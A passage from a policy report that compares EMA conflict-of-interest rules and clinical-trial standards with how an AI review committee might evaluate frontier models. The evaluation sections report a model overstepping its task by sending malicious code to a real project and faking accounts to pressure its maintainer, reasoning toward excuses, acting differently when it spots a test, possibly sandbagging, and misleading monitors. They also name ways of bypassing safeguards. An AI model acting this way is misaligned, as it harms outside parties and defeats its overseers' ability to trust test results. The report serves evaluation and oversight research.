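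The EMA had argued that the two medicines were not rivals, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for people who wanted to stop. The judges replied that a doctor might switch a patient from one to the other. They accepted that the need for expertise can justify relaxing the rules somewhat, but not letting someone with a current interest in a rival product join the group without any restriction.

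The ruling soon affected an unrelated medicine, the Alzheimer's treatment lecanemab. The EMA's neurology advisory group had met to discuss it three days before the ruling. The EMA annulled the group's advice, and the company's oral explanation to the CHMP, due on 19 March, did not take place, according to Alzheimer Europe (2024).

The EMA then tightened its policy. Previously, an investigator in a company trial had to leave only for the final deliberation and vote on the product concerned. Now the investigator must also leave for the discussion and take no part in reviewing other products for the same condition. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Outcome of Public consultation on Policy 0044* (2025), specialists whom a committee consults on single questions now follow the same rules as committee members. The revision also applies the rules for companies to hospital units that make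 medicines, but not to the rest of the hospital.

D & A Pharma waited more than three and a half years for its judgment. An AI developer would gain little from winning after so long, because its model would be obsolete. A review body for AI should therefore name its rapporteurs before the assessment starts and give the developer a few days to object.

### Declarations and the 2025 checks

Every EMA expert declares interests at least once a year. Software assigns each declaration an interest level, and EMA staff then decide what the expert may do in each activity. The agency publishes the experts' declarations and CVs, and its committee minutes record who could not take part in which item.

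In its yearly report on independence, the European Medicines Agency (2026) says that staff compared the declarations of all 934 experts who registered in 2025 with their CVs and found errors in 46 declarations (4.9%). In 15 cases, the expert had left out a recent company job, advisory role or trial that was listed in the CV. Another 14 experts had omitted a university, hospital or other research organisation, which the new policy requires them to declare. The remaining 17 had declared something unnecessary or put details or dates in the wrong place.

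The EMA also examined a random sample of 225 members of its committees and other groups who had served since the new policy took effect. It made 23 findings, 17 of which concerned inconsistencies between declarations and CVs, or between versions of a declaration. The others concerned poor records, incomplete minutes and outdated declarations. None had resulted in an expert with a competing interest taking part in a meeting or agenda item from which the rules excluded them.

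This is a good result, but finding no such case in a sample of 225 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. The checks also rely mainly on documents that the experts supply, and a CV will seldom reveal a shareholding that an expert has left out of a declaration. In 2025 the EMA investigated two experts after learning that they might have omitted interests. One had an undeclared financial interest and the other was advising a drug company. The EMA concluded that neither had acted intentionally or with gross negligence. One gave up the interest and the other stopped working for the EMA.

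Only a few companies develop frontier AI models, so a review body could require each of them to list the experts and institutions it pays, then check experts' declarations of interest against those lists. US law already requires drug companies to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes these reports in a database called Open Payments.

### The complaint that strict rules exclude expertise

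The EMA received 35 responses when it consulted on the new policy. EFPIA (2024), the European drug companies' federation, warned that strict rules could limit access to suitable experts. It cited a fall in non-commercial clinical trials in the EU from 1,250 in 2018 to 966 in 2023, which leaves fewer doctors with research experience. It suggested letting experts earn up to a set amount from companies without losing eligibility. EFPIA also pointed out that the new ban on working on products for the same condition could cover more medicines than the old ban on rival products. This would be a particular problem in fields with few specialists, such as gene therapy.

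In the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on the draft revision of EMA's Policy* (2025), BioArctic and Eisai, the companies behind lecanemab, objected that the policy excludes people with industry experience but admits experts who have already taken a public position on a medicine. According to BioArctic, the experts who remained in the lecanemab review had publicly supported competing scientific theories. Eisai preferred the approach of the FDA, which it said rejects prospective advisers who comment publicly on a medicine beforehand.

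Some patient groups also feared exclusion. EFA (2025), which represents people with allergies and airway diseases, warned that patients could lose their place in important discussions because they had advised companies on what patients need. Two patient organisations asked the EMA not to count advice given through boards run by patient groups as a conflict of interest. The EMA refused because these boards help guide the development of medicines. Cancer Patients Europe was more satisfied, since people from organisations that receive company grants could still take part.

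Sharon Batt of Dalhousie University and seven colleagues thought the rules too lenient. They asked for a longer cooling-off period and wanted experts to declare company hospitality and any company money they receive through intermediaries. Health Action International (2024), a campaign group, wanted the EMA to set the highest standard of any regulator.

The EMA replied that the changes would have little or no effect on its committees, because most rapporteurs are long-standing employees of national agencies. It expected outside specialists to be harder to find, and said it might look for doctors who treat a disease as well as those who have run trials, and could also call expert witnesses. The EMA also said that excluding people for their publicly stated opinions would not respect freedom of speech, and that its groups contain members with different perspectives.

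The early evidence supports the EMA's prediction about committees. Only four members of its committees and other groups had an interest that the new policy made incompatible with membership, and all four gave it up to stay. We can infer little from this about outside specialists, who may never have been invited.

An AI review body could not rely on the same sources of independent experts as the EMA. Few governments have AI assessors with long careers in public service. Network defenders and virologists would be the nearest equivalent to doctors who treat patients but run no trials, since they understand the harms and may have no ties to developers. They could judge how much a test result matters, but many could not run the test themselves.

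### Five candidates for an AI committee

Suppose a committee is about to review a model from Developer A. The table applies the rules in Annex 1 to five candidates, with "AI developer" in place of "pharmaceutical company".

| Candidate | May vote on the model | May be its rapporteur | How this could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employee of any AI developer | No | No | Leaves the job and, if it was at Developer A, waits three years |
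| Engineer who left Developer A two years ago | No | No | Waits one more year |
| Academic whose group has a grant from Developer A | Yes | No | Grant ends |
| Shareholder in any AI developer | No | No | Sells the shares |
| Employee of a firm that developers pay to test models | No | No | Leaves the firm, probably with a wait for models it tested |

The ban on current employees also covers staff of Developer A's competitors. This is sensible because a competitor would gain if the committee refused the model, just as AD 04's developer might have gained from the refusal of Hopveus.

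The former engineer could join the committee and vote on other developers' models immediately. But if the engineer had worked on a particular product, Annex 1 would also prevent them from leading the assessment, as rapporteur, of products for the same condition. Drugs treat different conditions, such as diabetes and cancer, whereas frontier models mostly compete for the same uses. Read literally, the rule would stop the engineer from leading the assessment of any frontier model for three years. A ban limited to the former employer's models is probably enough, as long as the engineer has no remaining financial interest.

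That condition may be hard to meet, because developers often pay staff partly in shares. An engineer who kept them would count as a current shareholder and could not do any committee work. Selling them would solve the problem, but shares in a private company can be difficult to sell.

If a model stays current for 10 to 15 months, two to four generations will also pass in the three years before the engineer can assess a former employer's work, and much of their inside knowledge will be out of date. A shorter period would preserve more of that knowledge but give the engineer's loyalty to former colleagues less time to fade.

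Whether the academic can vote depends on the form of the funding. A grant to the university for the academic's research is an indirect interest and allows a vote. Personal payment from the developer would be a financial interest and would exclude the academic, as would a joint project to develop the model under an agreement with the company. An academic with a grant could also be rapporteur for a competing model, since the grant rule covers only the donor's products. That looks too lenient for AI, because a grant holder might hesitate to help the donor's main rival.

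The shareholder rule would affect many people with ordinary savings, since large listed technology companies develop some frontier models. Diversified funds would remain acceptable, but funds holding only technology shares would not. The EMA's policy also counts a business as a pharmaceutical company if it has significant influence over one. Under an equivalent rule for AI, shares in a cloud provider could exclude an expert if the provider had significant influence over a developer.

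### Evaluation firms as contract research organisations

Drug companies often hire contract research organisations to run trials. Policy 0044 treats these organisations, and consultancies that help prepare applications, as pharmaceutical companies. Their employees cannot work for the EMA, even on a product their firm has never handled.

Applied to AI, this rule would exclude everyone at a firm that tests models under contract for developers. The reasoning is sound, because a firm that hopes for another contract has a motive not to upset its customers. But the committee would lose some of the most experienced testers. A firm would have to choose between working for developers and for the review body, and would probably choose the body only if it offered steady work.

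Non-profit evaluators are harder to classify. The policy counts a non-profit whose main aim is research as a research organisation, but research on a product under an agreement with a company can still exclude the researcher. The policy makes an exception when the company only supplies a medicine, for example for a trial that the investigators initiated. An evaluator that designs its own tests and receives only access to a model would resemble those investigators. One that runs the tests a developer asks for is more like a contract research organisation, whether or not it charges a fee.

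Staff of government institutes would face fewer problems, because the policy does not count a public authority's scientific advice as consultancy. They would still need to keep advice separate from assessment.

Expert witnesses would be especially useful here. A paid evaluator could explain which tests the firm ran, how much effort it put into each, and what it had no time to try, then answer questions from the committee and the developer. The committee's own teams would have to repeat the important tests, because they could not treat the testimony as an independent result.

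### The Scientific Panel's independence rules

The EU's Scientific Panel on AI has much shorter rules. Under Article 10 of the European Commission's regulation, a member may not be employed by a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during the two-year term, or have a contractual relationship with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any interest that might compromise their impartiality, or could reasonably be seen to, including relevant circumstances of close family. They must update the declaration when their circumstances change, and the AI Office can dismiss members who break the rules.

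Article 10 clearly excludes only one of the five candidates, the current employee. The engineer could join the panel the day after leaving Developer A, because the regulation has no cooling-off period. It does not mention shares, so the shareholder would have to declare them and the Commission would decide whether they mattered. The academic's eligibility would depend on the terms of the grant. The evaluator's contract is with the testing firm, not the developer, so a literal reading might admit the evaluator too.

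The Commission must also select members for their independence and impartiality, so it could reject any of these people. However, neither they nor a developer could predict its decision from that requirement, as they could from the rules in Annex 1.

Article 10 may be too broad in one respect. A university that publishes its own AI model could count as a provider, and most panel members work at universities. If the Commission excluded all of that university's professors, it would repeat the General Court's mistake about the hospital. The Commission can avoid this by relying on the words about affecting independence.

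The panel's secretariat must publish each member's CV and declaration of interests on a Commission website. It does not have to publish which tasks it excluded a member from, whereas the EMA publishes this in its minutes. Readers may therefore know that a member has a tie to a developer but not how the Commission handled it.

The Hopveus judgment probably also applies to the panel, because the right to impartial treatment binds all EU institutions. If the AI Office withdrew a model after an alert, and a member who helped prepare the alert was advising a rival developer, the model's developer could challenge the decision because of this conflict without having to prove bias. The Commission could reply that the panel only gives advice, but so did the experts in the Hopveus case. Detailed restrictions like those in Annex 1 would protect the Commission's decisions as well as the panel's reputation.

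### Computing credits, model access and donors

The EMA's list does not name some ties that matter in AI, such as the free computing credits that developers and cloud companies can give researchers. These would probably count as "other funding" to the expert's institution, so the recipient could vote on the donor's model but not lead its assessment. Credits that work only for testing the donor's model are closer to free medicine for an independent trial. General credits are more like cash, because the researcher can spend them on any computing work.

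Early or unusually deep access to a model is harder to value than a financial interest. It may involve no money, but an evaluator's next publication can depend on it, and the developer can withdraw it after a critical report. Unless the law guarantees that access, experts should at least declare their access agreements, including any right the developer has to delay or edit what they publish.

Advocacy donors pose a different problem, because a foundation that supports or opposes stricter AI regulation may fund a researcher for years. The European Medicines Agency's Policy 0044 deals with ties to companies and research organisations, so it generally does not cover a grant from a foundation without such ties. When Batt and colleagues asked that experts declare company money that passes through intermediaries, the agency answered that expecting experts to report indirect industry funding that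 did not specifically support their work would be disproportionate.

The panel's broader wording has an advantage here because it requires members to declare anything that could reasonably appear to compromise their impartiality. That would probably include a large grant from a campaigning foundation, and perhaps computing credits and special access.

Excluding everyone with such a donor would leave very few independent AI safety researchers and would come close to excluding people for their opinions, which the EMA refuses to do. A committee could instead publish the funding and choose two rapporteurs who do not depend on the same donor.

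## What clinical trials show and what model evaluations show

Impartial experts can still reach the wrong decision if their evidence is weak. For most new medicines, the CHMP relies on clinical trials whose basic design regulators and companies settled decades ago. A committee reviewing frontier models would have to interpret several kinds of tests with no common design, and a reassuring result from any of them could have more than one explanation.

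### What makes a drug trial usable

Regulators give the most weight in an application to studies called pivotal trials. The main rules for these trials are in *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), which covers applications in Europe, Japan and the United States. It comes from ICH, a body through which medicines regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards.

In an exploratory trial, researchers may change the design or choose what to test as results come in. Such trials help a company decide what to study next, but ICH does not accept them as formal proof that a medicine works. That proof normally has to come from a confirmatory trial, which tests a hypothesis the company stated beforehand. Before the trial begins, the company must write a protocol that sets out the design and the main features of the statistical analysis.

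The protocol defines which patients can take part. Early trials often recruit a narrow group in which an effect is easiest to see. By the confirmatory stage, ICH wants the participants to resemble the people who will eventually take the medicine.

Researchers then randomly assign participants to receive the medicine or to a comparison group, which receives a placebo or an existing treatment. With enough patients, this makes the groups similar in age, severity of illness and even characteristics nobody measured. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the medicine is the likely cause. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving which treatment, so their expectations cannot favour one group.

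The protocol also names the primary endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded. ICH recommends only one in most cases. A company that measured 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one apparent success. In a later addition to the guideline, ICH tells companies to define exactly what effect they are estimating. According to *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, the definition covers the treatment, the patients, the endpoint and the summary measure used to compare the groups.

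The result should come with a confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data. Suppose 15% of 500 patients on a medicine relapse, compared with 20% of 500 on a placebo. The medicine appears to prevent five relapses per 100 patients, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 9.7. With 2,500 patients in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 2.9 to 7.1, and the committee could be much more confident that the benefit was worth having.

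The smaller trial would probably not be enough by itself. In *Points to Consider on Application with 1. Meta-analyses; 2. One Pivotal Study* (2001), the EMA, then known as the EMEA, set out what it expects from a company with only one pivotal trial. The statistical evidence usually has to be considerably stronger than the 5% threshold, the estimate precise, and the effect similar in different groups of patients. No single hospital should dominate the result. A company also cannot make up for an inconclusive trial by pooling it with a positive one afterwards.

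Inspectors can visit the hospitals that ran a trial and compare the figures in the application with patients' medical records. They can check whether the patients met the entry criteria and whether doctors failed to report side effects.

Not every application meets this standard. Roes (2023) told a statisticians' workshop that a "relevant proportion" of applications, including some for rare diseases, rely on pivotal trials with no control group. These trials repeatedly cause difficulties for the EMA's assessors. The CHMP therefore has experience judging weaker evidence, and it can at least say how that evidence falls short of an agreed standard.

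### How testers examine a model

AI developers usually start by testing what a model can do, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models. If the model crosses a threshold for severe harm, developers add safeguards and test those. Government testers also study how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful.

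A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help cause a particular harm. For example, testers identify the steps that would stop most people from making a pathogen and write tasks that represent those steps. For cyberattacks, they often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They give the model suitable tools and count how often it succeeds. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled. It also used to give models access to the open internet, but no longer does so by default.

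The choice of endpoint matters as much as it does in a drug trial. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the UK institute's 32-step network attack. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Using the average number of steps as the endpoint, instead of finishing the attack, makes the new model look like a solid improvement rather than a breakthrough.

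To test safeguards, a team tries to get forbidden help from a model with its protections switched on. The team may disguise a request, split it into harmless-looking parts or, if it has the model's weights, train the model further. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. This safeguard was effective and selective, but further training by a user might undo it.

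A behaviour test puts a model in a situation where it could do something its users or developers would not want. UK AISI built a large one after its cyber testing went wrong in July 2026. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

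In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether this was an isolated case. Each gave a model a cyber challenge, a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI model ran the simulation, so no command reached the real internet. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason they gave in runs where they did not.

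| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
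| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but a committee should not treat them alike. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, or expected to. It might well attack if the attack were easier, or if its developer made it more capable without making it more likely to refuse such attacks.

A model can also avoid a bad score by not doing the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but some models often refused to help, and those runs provide little evidence of what the models would have done if they had taken part.

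### Comparing the evidence

The table compares a pivotal trial with the three kinds of model test.

| | Pivotal drug trial | Capability test | Safeguard test | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Patients like future users | Tasks that stand for a threat | Attacks that testers think of | Invented situations |
| Comparison | Randomised control group | Other models or human experts | The model without safeguards | Other models, or the same situation with one fact changed |
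| Main result | One endpoint fixed in advance | Share of tasks completed | Whether testers get through, and how quickly | Share of runs with a forbidden action |
| Result the company wants | A clear benefit | The model fails | The testers fail | No forbidden actions |
| Common cause of a misleading result | Too few patients to show a benefit | Testers fail to bring out an ability | Nobody tries the attack that works | The model recognises the test |

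A drug company has to show that its medicine works, so a careless trial usually hurts its case by hiding the benefit. An AI developer seeking approval hopes that a capability test will find no dangerous capabilities. Poor tools, vague instructions or too few attempts all make that result more likely, so a developer that pays for the test may gain from doing it badly.

Medicines regulators face a version of this problem in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If many patients in both groups forget their tablets, the drugs will look similar even if one is much worse. A committee reviewing a capability test should be just as suspicious of a result that careless testing could have produced.

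A general-purpose model also has no obvious equivalent of a clinical trial's primary endpoint. A trial of a heart drug can count heart attacks, but a model may cause harm in ways that nobody has thought to measure. Carpenter and Ezell list this "deep ambiguity" about harms among the reasons approval regulation may suit AI poorly.

### Weak elicitation and leaked questions

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. A single success at a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only reflect poor elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording that testers did not explore. The length of a test also matters. Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could handle in the supply-chain scenarios, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that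 longer tests might have produced more attacks.

A model could also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for this. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The system also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading increased METR's confidence. This approach was sensible, but part of the assurance came from the company whose model METR was assessing.

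A review body could also test its assessment teams. It could train a copy of a model to hide a skill the model is known to have, then give a team the copy without saying what is hidden. If the team cannot bring out that skill, its failure to find other dangerous skills should count as only weak evidence that the model lacks them.

Test questions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case a correct answer reflects memory more than ability. Suppose a model can solve 40% of new questions, but 50 of a test's 200 questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 55%. In a capability test, this exaggerates the danger. In a safeguard or behaviour test, having seen the questions is more likely to make a model look safe, because it may have learned the right response to a published scenario without learning to behave well in others.

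Keeping questions secret reduces this problem, which is an advantage of the classified US benchmark. But the Federation of American Scientists has pointed out that secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the questions. A review body could publish a sample of each test and keep the rest secret for assessments, replacing questions as they leak.

### Attackers who adapt

Most diseases do not change in response to a trial, although bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic. People who want to misuse an AI model may deliberately look for weaknesses in how it was tested, and they can keep trying until something works.

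Suppose a safeguard blocks all but one in 10,000 attempts to bypass it, and the attempts are independent. A tester who makes 100 random attempts has about a 1% chance of getting through. An attacker who makes 10,000 varied attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The attacker can then publish the successful method, and other people may get through on their first try. The average success rate in the original test would not predict this, because later attackers will copy the method that works instead of choosing one at random.

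A safeguard result is easier to interpret when it measures how much effort it takes to break the safeguard. A committee would learn more from knowing that five experienced people failed to break a safeguard in 200 hours than from knowing that it blocked 99.9% of attempts. But the result covers only the methods those five people knew. An attacker with new techniques, or with help from a newer AI model, may break the safeguard in much less time.

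### Models that recognise a test

People in a clinical trial know they are in one and may behave differently as a result, perhaps by taking their tablets more reliably. Randomisation limits the resulting bias, because people in the control group may change their behaviour in the same way. A behaviour test of an AI model usually has no comparable control group.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs a model may form that can distort a test. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack a target that it would leave alone in the real world, and the test will then overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model holds back because it realises that testers want to see whether it behaves well.

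They found signs of both by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included statements that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks still broke its instructions. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible behaviour test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models mentioned one much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better behaviour, because the newer models might only be better at spotting tests.

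A model's answers about a situation can differ from how it acts in it. In a separate experiment, the researchers restarted the incident from a summary of Mythos 5's earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When questioned, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every run they observed. Even with an added section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

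Mythos 5 often justified the attacks with poor reasoning. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such files too. Every invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They therefore suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing the task influences what the model concludes about the facts. A committee that read only the model's explanation might have taken the error for an honest mistake.

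Models also often recognise their developers' own tests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model, describes an automated audit in which an investigator used tools to examine the model's internal workings. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice, according to a result quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

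The size of the problem depends heavily on how often a model recognises a test. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and misbehaves in 2% of other runs, including all real use. If it recognises 40% of tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of 1.2%, which is fairly close to the rate in real use. If it recognises 95%, they will measure 0.1%, a twentieth of the rate in real use.

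Testers could estimate how clues that reveal a test affect a model's behaviour by removing them from a randomly chosen half of the runs and comparing the two halves. They could also build scenarios from records of real use. Neither method would remove every clue, but a committee would learn whether the model's behaviour got worse as the test became more realistic.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

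METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete, using tasks that skilled people have also attempted. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). The best models soon completed nearly all of them. A test like this can show that a model's ability exceeds a certain level, but not by how much.

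Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law required extra safeguards for models with time horizons above 24 hours, a committee could not have determined from this estimate whether the model needed them.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks, on which publicly available models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Human performance is therefore a less useful yardstick, and it is also expensive to measure. If three people each attempted 100 tasks of 27 hours, they would spend 8,100 hours in total, nearly five years of full-time work for one person.

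Computers can mark many coding and mathematics tasks automatically, but other tasks, such as choosing a research direction, need human judges. Newsroom America reports that METR therefore included tasks requiring judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, and that the models did worse than people on them. Training tends to improve the skills that computers can check, so a committee that relied on automatic scores could overestimate a model's general ability. It could also miss a dangerous skill that those scores don't measure.

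Outside statisticians have found further uncertainty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62 hours.

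The same re-analysis changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. METR's data therefore give a better estimate of how fast AI in general is improving than of how capable any one model is, but a licensing committee has to decide on one model at a time.

### What 10,000 clean runs can show

Suppose testers run a model *n* times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that probability falls to 5%. When *n* is large, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. The table applies this "rule of three" to a model that people use 100 million times a day.

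| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true number of failures could be zero in every row, but the test cannot rule out the number shown. 30,000 failures a day might be acceptable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are attacks on hospitals.

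The same arithmetic applies to medicines. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none suffers a particular side effect, up to one patient in 1,000 could still suffer it. Regulators accept this and keep monitoring the drug after approval. But a successful drug may take years to reach millions of patients, whereas a popular AI model can reach millions of users within days.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. If 10,000 runs consist of 100 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and a model tends to fail either all the attempts at a scenario or none, the test provides only about 100 independent observations. The upper bound is then close to 3%, a hundred times higher than it would be for 10,000 independent runs. Opus 5.5's clean record in the 100 supply-chain scenarios has the same limitation, no matter how many times the testers repeated each one.

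Finally, the runs have to resemble real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much an incident rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the rate fell to one in 120 million. The incidents look about 2,500 times rarer in the wider search, mainly because it includes many situations in which they were unlikely to happen. An ICH protocol prevents this confusion by defining the population before the trial starts.

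### Where AI evidence is stronger

AI assessors have an advantage over drug assessors in some respects, because they can copy a model exactly and run it thousands of times from the same starting point. A doctor cannot give a patient a drug, observe the result, then return the patient to the previous week and try a placebo. Järviniemi and colleagues did something close to this with Mythos 5, restarting it from the same summary with different facts added. Because everything else stayed the same, they could tell which facts changed the model's answers and which failed to stop the attacks.

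AI assessors can also examine far more of the record than medical inspectors can. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that had them. A drug trial inspector can usually compare only a sample of the data with hospital files.

Access to a model's reasoning and internal workings could help reviewers tell whether it has recognised a test, since it may not write this down. But researchers do not yet fully understand what they find inside a model, and its written reasoning may not reflect why it acted. The reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident at the company, in which its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's false justifications made its actions look acceptable.

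Researchers can also run randomised trials to measure how much a model helps people. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks related to making a biological threat. Each participant was randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Among both experts and students, those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

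METR's 2025 trial with 16 experienced software developers shows the value of a control group. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Experts' impressions of how much a model helps with a dangerous task could be just as wrong.

These trials share the main strengths of a pivotal drug trial, but they may take months, and the tools they test will be older by the time the results arrive. Researchers also cannot let volunteers make a real pathogen, so they use safer tasks that may be easier or harder than making one. A committee could reserve such trials for a few important questions and use faster tests to judge whether a newer model is likely to give more help than the one in the trial.

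### Safety arguments instead of a single endpoint

No single test can show that a frontier model is safe, so a developer can present a structured argument, often called a safety case. The developer makes a specific claim, such as that the model cannot meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, and sets out the evidence, the assumptions and the conditions under which the claim holds. Outside reviewers can trace the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion and look for weak steps, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review.

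This suits a general-purpose model because the developer can combine different kinds of evidence. For example, the developer might argue that the model lacks a dangerous skill, that its safeguards would block most requests for help anyway, and that staff would notice someone repeatedly trying to get past them. If any one of these defences were enough to prevent the harm, the argument would still hold if the developer were wrong about one, unless the same mistake affected all of them.

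However, an argument in which every step has to be right can be much less likely to be right than any single step. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the whole argument has a 77% chance (0.95⁵). A developer can also adjust the argument after seeing the results, as a drug company could if it chose its endpoint after the trial. The CHMP weighs different kinds of evidence too, but it can usually refer to a pivotal trial with a criterion for success set in advance. Developers could bring safety arguments closer to this standard by writing down, before testing begins, which results would make them abandon the claim.

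### Standards that reviewers could require now

Evaluators could adopt three practices from medicine without a scientific breakthrough. Government testers could write them into their agreements with developers, and the EU's AI Office could apply them to its own evaluations and ask providers to follow them.

Under pre-registration, the developer would give the review body a dated protocol before the main tests began. The protocol would identify the exact version of the model and describe the tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring method. For each risk, it would name a main result and the threshold for concern. It would also set the maximum share of runs in which the model could recognise the test without making the result unusable. The protocol could stay confidential until the tests were over, so that the model could not learn from it. Testers could still explore other questions, but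 would have to label the results as exploratory. The developer should also submit every relevant test, including abandoned ones, as the European Medicines Agency requires for drug trials.

To inspect a developer's evaluations, reviewers would compare the reported results with the original run records, read a sample of transcripts, and check that the developer had tested the version it planned to release. They would also need a complete list of the runs. Anthropic initially missed a set of transcripts because it had relied on an AI agent's search to identify the runs with internet access, and it found a fourth incident only after assembling records for METR. The terms of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research allowed METR to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A public review body should have at least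 the same right.

An independent team would rerun the most important tests. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The team would need nearly the same model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which developers may be reluctant to share. The Forum adds that few organisations can do this work and that assessors lack common technical standards.

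A rerun will seldom give the same figure, because models vary from one attempt to the next. If a developer reports 10 successes in 100 attempts and the second team gets 17, the difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 16 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts each and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 4 to 10 points, and the committee would have good reason to ask what the two teams had done differently.

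## Defining the product and weighing benefit against risk

The committee has to know exactly what it is approving. Similarly, a second team that reruns a developer's tests must agree with the developer on what counts as the same model. For a medicine, the law and decades of practice define the product. But an AI developer can change a model's safeguards or tools overnight, and may sell one model under two names.

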